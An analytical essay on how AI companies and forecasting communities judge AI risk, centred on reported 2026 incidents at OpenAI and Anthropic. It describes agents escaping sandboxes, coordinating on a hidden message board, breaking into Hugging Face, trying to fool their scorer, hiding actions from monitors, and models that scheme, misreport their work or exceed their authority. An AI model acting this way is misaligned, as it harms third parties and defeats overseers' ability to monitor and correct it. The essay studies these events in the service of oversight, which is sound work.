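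We can partly tell the explanations apart by watching how companies respond when circumstances change. If a company has misjudged the danger, new evidence should make it more careful, even if its rivals do nothing. If competition is keeping it from being more careful, it should slow down only when its rivals do or when it has a comfortable lead. If its leaders have accepted the risk, neither evidence nor a lead should change its behavior much, though lawsuits or the threat of regulation might. Events in 2026 provided a rough test of these predictions.

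### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To measure the models' full abilities, it left off many of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

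OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Late that month an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

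A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused it to fail. The leaders who handled the failure had the service rebuilt, but they did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, agents set up a new board the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring caught related activity on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

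People at the company had some of the important facts roughly eight weeks before its leaders understood them. This looks much more like misjudgement than acceptance of a known risk, since nobody seems to have weighed a possible attack on another company against the value of the test results. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why the staff on call in June let the run continue.

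It also suggests that a reporting rule would have been a more useful epistemic intervention than a briefing on extinction risk for OpenAI's chief executive, which would have made little difference on 27 June. Requiring staff to tell alignment researchers whenever agents communicate without permission might have prevented the attack. OpenAI is now writing such rules, which cover when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

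Another incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when a research model in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In July, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came 11 days after they regained internet access. Detection had improved, at least for this kind of behaviour, but the response was still slow if the 30-minute rule applied to the September alert.

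### Dissent and the employees' letter

Staff who think their leaders are wrong can argue with them, resign or go public. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team, and later that month its board set up a Safety and Security Committee. His criticism may have contributed to that decision, but the company was also starting to train a new flagship model and could have created the committee for that reason. Resignations also remove people who would probably have raised later warnings.

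In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It shows that some people inside the companies share their critics' concern about the speed of development. The letter is useful evidence because employees can see unreleased models and know how their companies handle problems.

The letter can't show how common that concern is. Employees who disagree don't sign, and some who agree will keep quiet to protect their careers. If 10% of a company's staff signed such a letter, the share who agreed with it could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%. People may also sign for different reasons. One may think the next model is dangerous, while another may think only that every company should slow down together, which would suggest that the problem is competition rather than misjudged risk.

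Later signatures would be even harder to interpret. By mid-August, all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and joined in signing a letter of that name, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Employees risk less by signing something their employer has endorsed, so their signatures are weaker evidence of strong concern. Regular anonymous surveys of all staff would reveal much more, particularly if they included questions about specific hazards.

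### Safety frameworks

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that early frameworks included conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. A framework can improve a company's judgement by making the company decide what would count as alarming before it has a valuable product to defend.

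Developers report the results of their risk assessments mainly to people inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes the arrangements at three developers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff assesses each model and reports to the company's leaders and the board's safety committee. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils. The advisers can influence a decision, but they depend on the company for information.

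OpenAI's framework affected how it handled its Astra model. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Roughly, this means it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI paused many tasks involving the model until they met stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of cyber risk.

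On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and cleared the model for release. The rating changed the timing of the release, the protections and who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI itself made the most important judgement, which was that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for the framework to allow release.

Frameworks can also direct attention to the wrong place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied mainly to models the company had released and covered internal ones only in some cases. The model behind most of the July attack was internal. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses automated systems to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated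 this monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not use it on the tests that led to the attack.

OpenAI now thinks its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be slightly generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its investigation after learning what to look for. Even so, the company had a useful tool and misjudged where it was needed. The extra computing may have contributed to its decision about where to use monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. When a sufficiently capable model is using tools, OpenAI now requires monitoring during all tests and all reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that an alignment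 test can now block a model before staff start using it.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The policy makes a response to danger depend on what rivals do, which is strong evidence for the explanation based on competition. A reasonable argument for the policy is that a careful developer that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer, and that a pledge it would abandon under pressure only misleads the public. But every company that isn't clearly ahead could use the same argument, so perhaps none of them would pause. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead,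 which gives it a reason to see the lead as small.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one goal: to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways round the company's biological-weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported success in October 2026. A dated goal with a clear comparison is much easier to check than a promise to be careful. However, Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result itself.

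### Outside testers

Outside testers usually examine a model before release and report privately to the developer, which decides how to respond and may publish a summary. Testers can bring skills and suspicions that the developer's staff lack, but they generally can't delay a release.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against using an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often, according to the model's system card (the safety document Anthropic published with it). Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. It had seen similar problems in its own tests, though, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

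Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and its own tests had not suggested this problem. Those tests recreated the conditions of the July incident and counted how often a model tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

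Both results can be correct, because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI had trained Astra with the July incident in mind, and Astra then performed perfectly on a test modelled on that incident. The institute's result suggests that the improvement did not extend to every kind of unauthorised action. No public evidence shows that the finding changed OpenAI's decision. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, and the finding became public more than three weeks later, although OpenAI may have known about it earlier.

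Outside testers seem to have more influence when they find a specific fault. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to embed outside evaluators in their companies, which could make such claims easier to check.

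### Who investigates the investigators?

In its review of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI identified several causes that its staff could act on. Before the attack, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents kept working on apparently impossible tasks, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get a passing score. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task and then stop or ask for help.

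METR and Redwood investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also described their attempts to understand the scorer. The difference matters because hiding the answers would not stop an agent from attacking the system that grades it.

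The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free model access for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that no important information was removed without a note in the text. Reviewers who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be tactful, and METR admits that while drafting and editing it was aware that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience discouraged them.

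The larger problem was the investigation's limited scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes among the excluded subjects. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not why staff warnings had failed to reach the right people, for which the public has only OpenAI's account.

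One reader of the forum version (*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*) blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log all such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A complete log would also help show whether the published incidents are typical.

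Even the limited review gave the investigators more than they first expected, and OpenAI did want at least some of its conclusions checked. It originally planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to provide more complete data after they pointed out gaps.

### What the companies paused

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work, which is the clearest sign that the incidents affected their decisions. OpenAI described its summer pauses in its August and September posts, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the autumn pause. Anthropic announced its first pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers its later delays.

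| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September |
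| Anthropic | Its riskier RL training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Six extra weeks, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced on 30 November |

Some research continued during these pauses. OpenAI ran smaller experiments during the summer and restarted other work once it met the new security rules. Accounts differ on what led to the autumn pause. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) linked it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, whereas OpenAI later attributed it to the research model's escape in September.

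The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of internal testing stopping a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Customers would value this, but persistence had also contributed to the July attack.

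OpenAI gave up a planned product over a test result, which is hard to explain if its leaders had simply accepted the risk. But the decision came during intense public scrutiny. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down, and a second public attack would have been very damaging. OpenAI may have come to judge the danger more accurately, or it may have kept the same estimate and seen that it now had more to lose by taking the risk.

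Competition did not prevent the pauses either. Shortly before OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, but by the end of the month it had disclosed a pause of its own. Anthropic went further in November, when its model led a widely used index of AI capability, so that decision is consistent with a policy of pausing only when ahead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, although Amodei called the delays costly. The delays lasted only weeks, while the leading closed models were three to nine months ahead of open-weight ones. We still don't know whether either company would stop for six months while its rivals continued.

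### Accidents and arguments

The companies already knew the general arguments before the accidents of 2026. OpenAI illustrated its account of July with a ten-year-old example in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game kept collecting points and never finished the race. Amodei has worked on AI's risks since 2016. But the companies lacked accurate knowledge of their own systems and staff, including which tests had no monitoring and where a warning could get stuck.

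The Hugging Face attack revealed much of this within weeks and changed training methods, monitoring rules and release plans. It's hard to find an argument or outreach campaign that affected a developer so visibly and so quickly. Anthropic also had accidents to learn from. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

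But a company learns little from an accident that nobody recognises. The forbidden internet access in May and the alert in June were also accidents, and OpenAI kept the tests running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The July attack was different because it harmed another company, which disclosed it before OpenAI had discovered its own role. Publicity and the threat of regulation may explain part of the response, but not all of it, since a company concerned only with its reputation would have had little reason to work out how impossible tasks affected its agents.

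Earlier arguments also made the accident more informative. Safety researchers had spent years arguing for reading models' reasoning, setting capability thresholds and giving outsiders access. Without that work, OpenAI would have known less about what to look for in the agents' records, and METR and Redwood might not have been ready to help. These arguments may have influenced developers more than the timing suggests, but no available evidence separates their influence from the effect of the attack.

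Learning from accidents also works only when the failures are small enough to survive, and the lessons of one accident may be too narrow. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, and Astra's results in the British tests are a reason to take that warning seriously. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confident in its new safeguards, and about three weeks later another model reached the internet.

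OpenAI tried a safer way to learn during its autumn pause. Before restarting its most capable models, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI designed and judged the exercise itself, but it looked for evidence that its safeguards would fail before relying on them. A similar exercise in May could have exposed some of the same weaknesses before agents used them against Hugging Face.

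## Can expert and forecasting communities make themselves and those they advise more accurate?

Advisers can improve an official's beliefs about AI risk only if their own beliefs are more accurate. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction in time for the scores to be useful, so researchers have compared groups with rival claims to expertise, watched them argue, and scored their forecasts on questions whose answers are now known.

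### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were mostly superforecasters. Between June and October 2022 they made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, joined mixed teams and then reviewed another team's reasoning. The institute offered money for persuading others.

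According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. (A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.) The groups disagreed most about AI's risks. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

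Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially when no result was likely to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, possibly because they mostly talked to people who agreed with them.

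The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered waiting a week for replies and arguing in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who took part were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted concern about AI risk for years.

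Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. Members of the public gave a median 5% chance of extinction when the institute asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test this, so part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% could come from how people handle small numbers.

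By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this question and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

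Those four questions all depend largely on how fast language models improve, so their results are closer to a single result than to four independent ones. Any one of them favours the experts' view of AI progress by only two to four to one, whereas all four would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. The results also don't show how likely extinction is, since someone could have foreseen the medal and still been far too worried, or not worried enough, about what comes later.

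Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simply extending the current trend. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so officials can't yet use these scores to decide whose estimate of the long-term risk to believe. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

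### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking, sometimes on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

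The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even this small drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

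Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that it would do severe damage at some point in the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived.

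Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain result has a one-in-five chance. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The gap between those figures measures how much she would learn. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative, but the questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered much less to the other.

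One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar tester would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face was one such demonstration, although it didn't settle the METR question. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to check whether it moved the sceptics as they had said it would.

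This kind of stubbornness also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars in those fields who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. The AI groups' lack of movement is less surprising because they had only arguments and forecasts, while those scholars could often run an experiment together.

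### A panel that AI keeps overtaking

The Forecasting Research Institute's latest project surveys the same people over several years, so it can show whether they correct their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. When the project launched publicly in November 2025, it had 339 experts, whose forecasts were well short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

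Some of those forecasts soon proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was less impressive than it looked, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Still, the median expert had expected it to take about five years to reach that score.

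The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a similar example. In spring 2026, the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results at 3.1 hours.

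Biosecurity experts made a more worrying mistake when they expected AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a model had already matched them in early 2025, so anyone relying on the experts' timetable would have prepared about five years late. The same experts thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

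The errors run in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in an open survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The panel's members are also learning, though slowly. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, experts who answered twice moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while superforecasters, who had been furthest behind on AI progress, moved from 7.50 to 7.89. Yet the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, on a demanding definition that requires it to beat very good professionals at almost all desk work.

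The institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress was the closest match to reality. It first mistakenly reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, and changed the wording after readers pointed out the error. An official who had read only the first version would have seen a probability that nobody on the panel had given.

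Median expert forecasts of AI capabilities are probably too slow, so advisers have reason to brief officials on the faster forecasts as well. The record doesn't justify the same correction to estimates of catastrophic risk, because that risk also depends on how well safeguards work and how societies respond. The panel's misses on coding tests are weak evidence about either.

### A small field with shared funders

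Sceptics of AI risk complain instead that the people who warn about it belong to a closed group. In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how overlapping networks interested in effective altruism and existential risk grew into a single field. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Together these attract recruits, shape their views and produce the knowledge that the recruits take into companies, universities and governments.

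A student might first read about AI risk on one of the forums, get career advice from an organisation in the same network, win a prize for an essay, and then have her research funded by a foundation that supports all three. This can narrow the range of opinion even if nobody suppresses dissent, because students who find the argument weak tend to go and do something else. Those who stay may then take one another's agreement as evidence for the argument.

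Deference makes the problem worse. A long 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, became a standard reference for when AI might transform the economy. If fifty people adopt her date with small adjustments, their fifty forecasts provide little more information than one. Rosenberg and colleagues found possible signs of similar deference on both sides, since one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think a more likely explanation is that a trusted colleague's change of view would signal new evidence. That is reasonable, but such a change is a useful signal only if some of those colleagues are examining the evidence for themselves.

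The field's defenders can reply that a belief's origins don't show whether it is true. The atmospheric scientists who warned about CFCs were also a small, like-minded network, and they were right. Concern about AI has since spread well beyond the original group. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were prominent machine learning researchers long before they warned about extinction, and neither owed his career to the field's funders.

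Open Philanthropy, the main funder, has also paid people to disagree with it. It funded the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics kept their views. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon, and the other to a critique of a popular argument for sudden loss of control. Open Philanthropy probably wasn't looking only for agreement, then, but it did choose which questions to fund, and its staff helped choose the collaboration's participants who were concerned about AI risk.

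Given this criticism, agreement among AI safety researchers should count for less as evidence than the same agreement among people with different training and funding. The criticism doesn't affect results that an outsider can check, such as a test in which a model evades its monitor.

### When sharing results misleads a group

Philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses formal models to show that researchers who share everything can be less accurate than researchers who share less.

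In one model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. (In a 2010 version, Zollman made both success rates unknown.) Each doctor has some degree of confidence in the new treatment and uses whichever treatment looks better to her. She then updates her view by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. If everyone gives up on the new treatment, nobody will produce the evidence that could restore confidence in it.

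Suppose, for example, that the new treatment works 51% of the time, but the doctors can't tell whether the figure is 51% or 49%. Five doctors each think there is a 55% chance that it is the better treatment, so each tries it on ten patients. Under Bayes' rule, a doctor will abandon the treatment once she has seen at least six more failures than successes.

If all five doctors share everything, they see the same 50 results. There is about a 20% chance that at most 22 of these will be successes, in which case all five stop using the better treatment at once and it is lost. If they instead share results in a ring, each sees only her own and those of her two neighbours. All five would then stop only if the total were 20 successes or fewer, which has a less than 8% chance. Usually at least one doctor sees better results and continues, and her later results can persuade the others to return to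 the treatment. But the ring also takes longer to agree when the early results are good.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far this finding extends in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They varied the group size, the number of trials and the difference between the options. Sparse networks had an advantage only when learning was hard, with few researchers, little data and options of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, dense groups were about as accurate and faster. In the example, suppose the treatment worked 60% of the time, the doctors were choosing between success rates of 60% and 40%, and each had 100 patients. The chance that a fully connected group would abandon the treatment in the first round falls to about two in a million.

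AI raises both kinds of question. A developer can test a safeguard thousands of times, so researchers should share those results immediately. Choosing between broad approaches to AI safety looks more like the hard case, because there are few researchers and the early results are ambiguous. If the whole field dropped an approach after two disappointing papers, researchers might never learn that it worked.

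Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues warn against advising real scientists to communicate less, because the benefit depends heavily on details that nobody can measure. The model also leaves out funders, deference and dishonesty. A safer way to get the same protection is to keep paying a few people to pursue unfashionable ideas while everyone reads everyone's results. Zollman found in a 2010 paper that stubborn starting beliefs can protect a well-connected group in a similar way. On that view, the tournament participants who refused to change their minds may have been useful to the field as a whole, though they didn't help an official who wanted a single number.

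### Training, teams and averaging

The evidence on how to improve forecasts is much better for ordinary political questions. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a contest in which research teams tried to predict world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different experimental conditions.

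Training took the least effort. Chang and colleagues' *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction in habits such as starting from base rates improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Working in teams helped more. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals after the first year. The project also grouped its top 2% of forecasters into teams. A 2015 study by Mellers, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that these superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

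Combining forecasts may be the most useful method, since it requires no extra work from the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. The Good Judgment Project went further by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the average further from 50%.

Pushing a group's average forecast further from 50% makes sense because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, each finds a different clue, and each ends up at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had all five independent clues would multiply the five odds together and arrive at nearly 99%. If all five people had instead read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%. The push should therefore be smaller the more the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which means it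 should be small for a group as closely connected as AI safety researchers.

The project's questions mostly resolved within a year, and its forecasters learned from frequent feedback. An adviser could therefore expect these gains mainly on short-term questions about AI, such as whether a particular safeguard will survive six months of attacks.

### Two governments' forecasting platforms

The United States and the United Kingdom have both used these methods inside government. From 2010 until about 2020, thousands of US intelligence staff bet play money on world events in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on classified networks. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was about a third more accurate than this market, even though the market's users had access to classified information. The project's own prediction market was only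 about as accurate as the intelligence market, so much of the best method's advantage probably came from how it combined forecasts.

The British platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 under the Cabinet Office. A year later, The Economist reported in *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. That is an average of about eight per person, and only around 200 people took part regularly.

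Both governments adopted the method, but no public account traces a policy decision to either platform. Secrecy may hide some examples. Another likely reason is that the platforms were separate from the written assessments that ministers and presidents read, so their probabilities appeared there only if an analyst added them. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern in American cities, where changes to existing letters usually lasted but new letters usually did not.

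A smaller British reform fits that pattern better. Intelligence assessments there now use a standard scale that gives words a numerical meaning, so "likely" means 55% to 75%. The scale changed a document that officials already read. It stops readers from taking "likely" to mean 95% and lets someone check later how accurate the assessments were, though it doesn't make the analysts more accurate.

AI developers have made less visible use of forecasting. Google has run two internal prediction markets, but there is no sign that either affected its decisions about AI risk. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot that the testing group METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI took over much of AI research. This is a sensible use of forecasting, because a test result means little to a company's board until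 somebody works out what it implies. However, the pilot was small, and no developer has said that the results changed its plans.

### Playing out a crisis

Scenario exercises put decision-makers in an imagined future instead of asking them for a probability. Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict improves predictions of its outcome. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real disputes and asked them to pick the outcome from a list. People who only read the material were right 27% of the time, game theorists 37%, and students who played the parties 64%. Role play seems to help because each side's moves depend on the other's, and those interactions are hard to work out alone.

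Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to imagine different futures for a country in detail. They found each story more plausible as they filled it in, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. A briefer who uses a month-by-month account of an AI takeover risks the same effect, unless she also presents an equally detailed story in which things go well.

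*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The facilitators observed that players often raced each other and that good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate. Without before-and-after measurements or a comparison group, we can't tell whether players left with more accurate beliefs or did anything differently at work.

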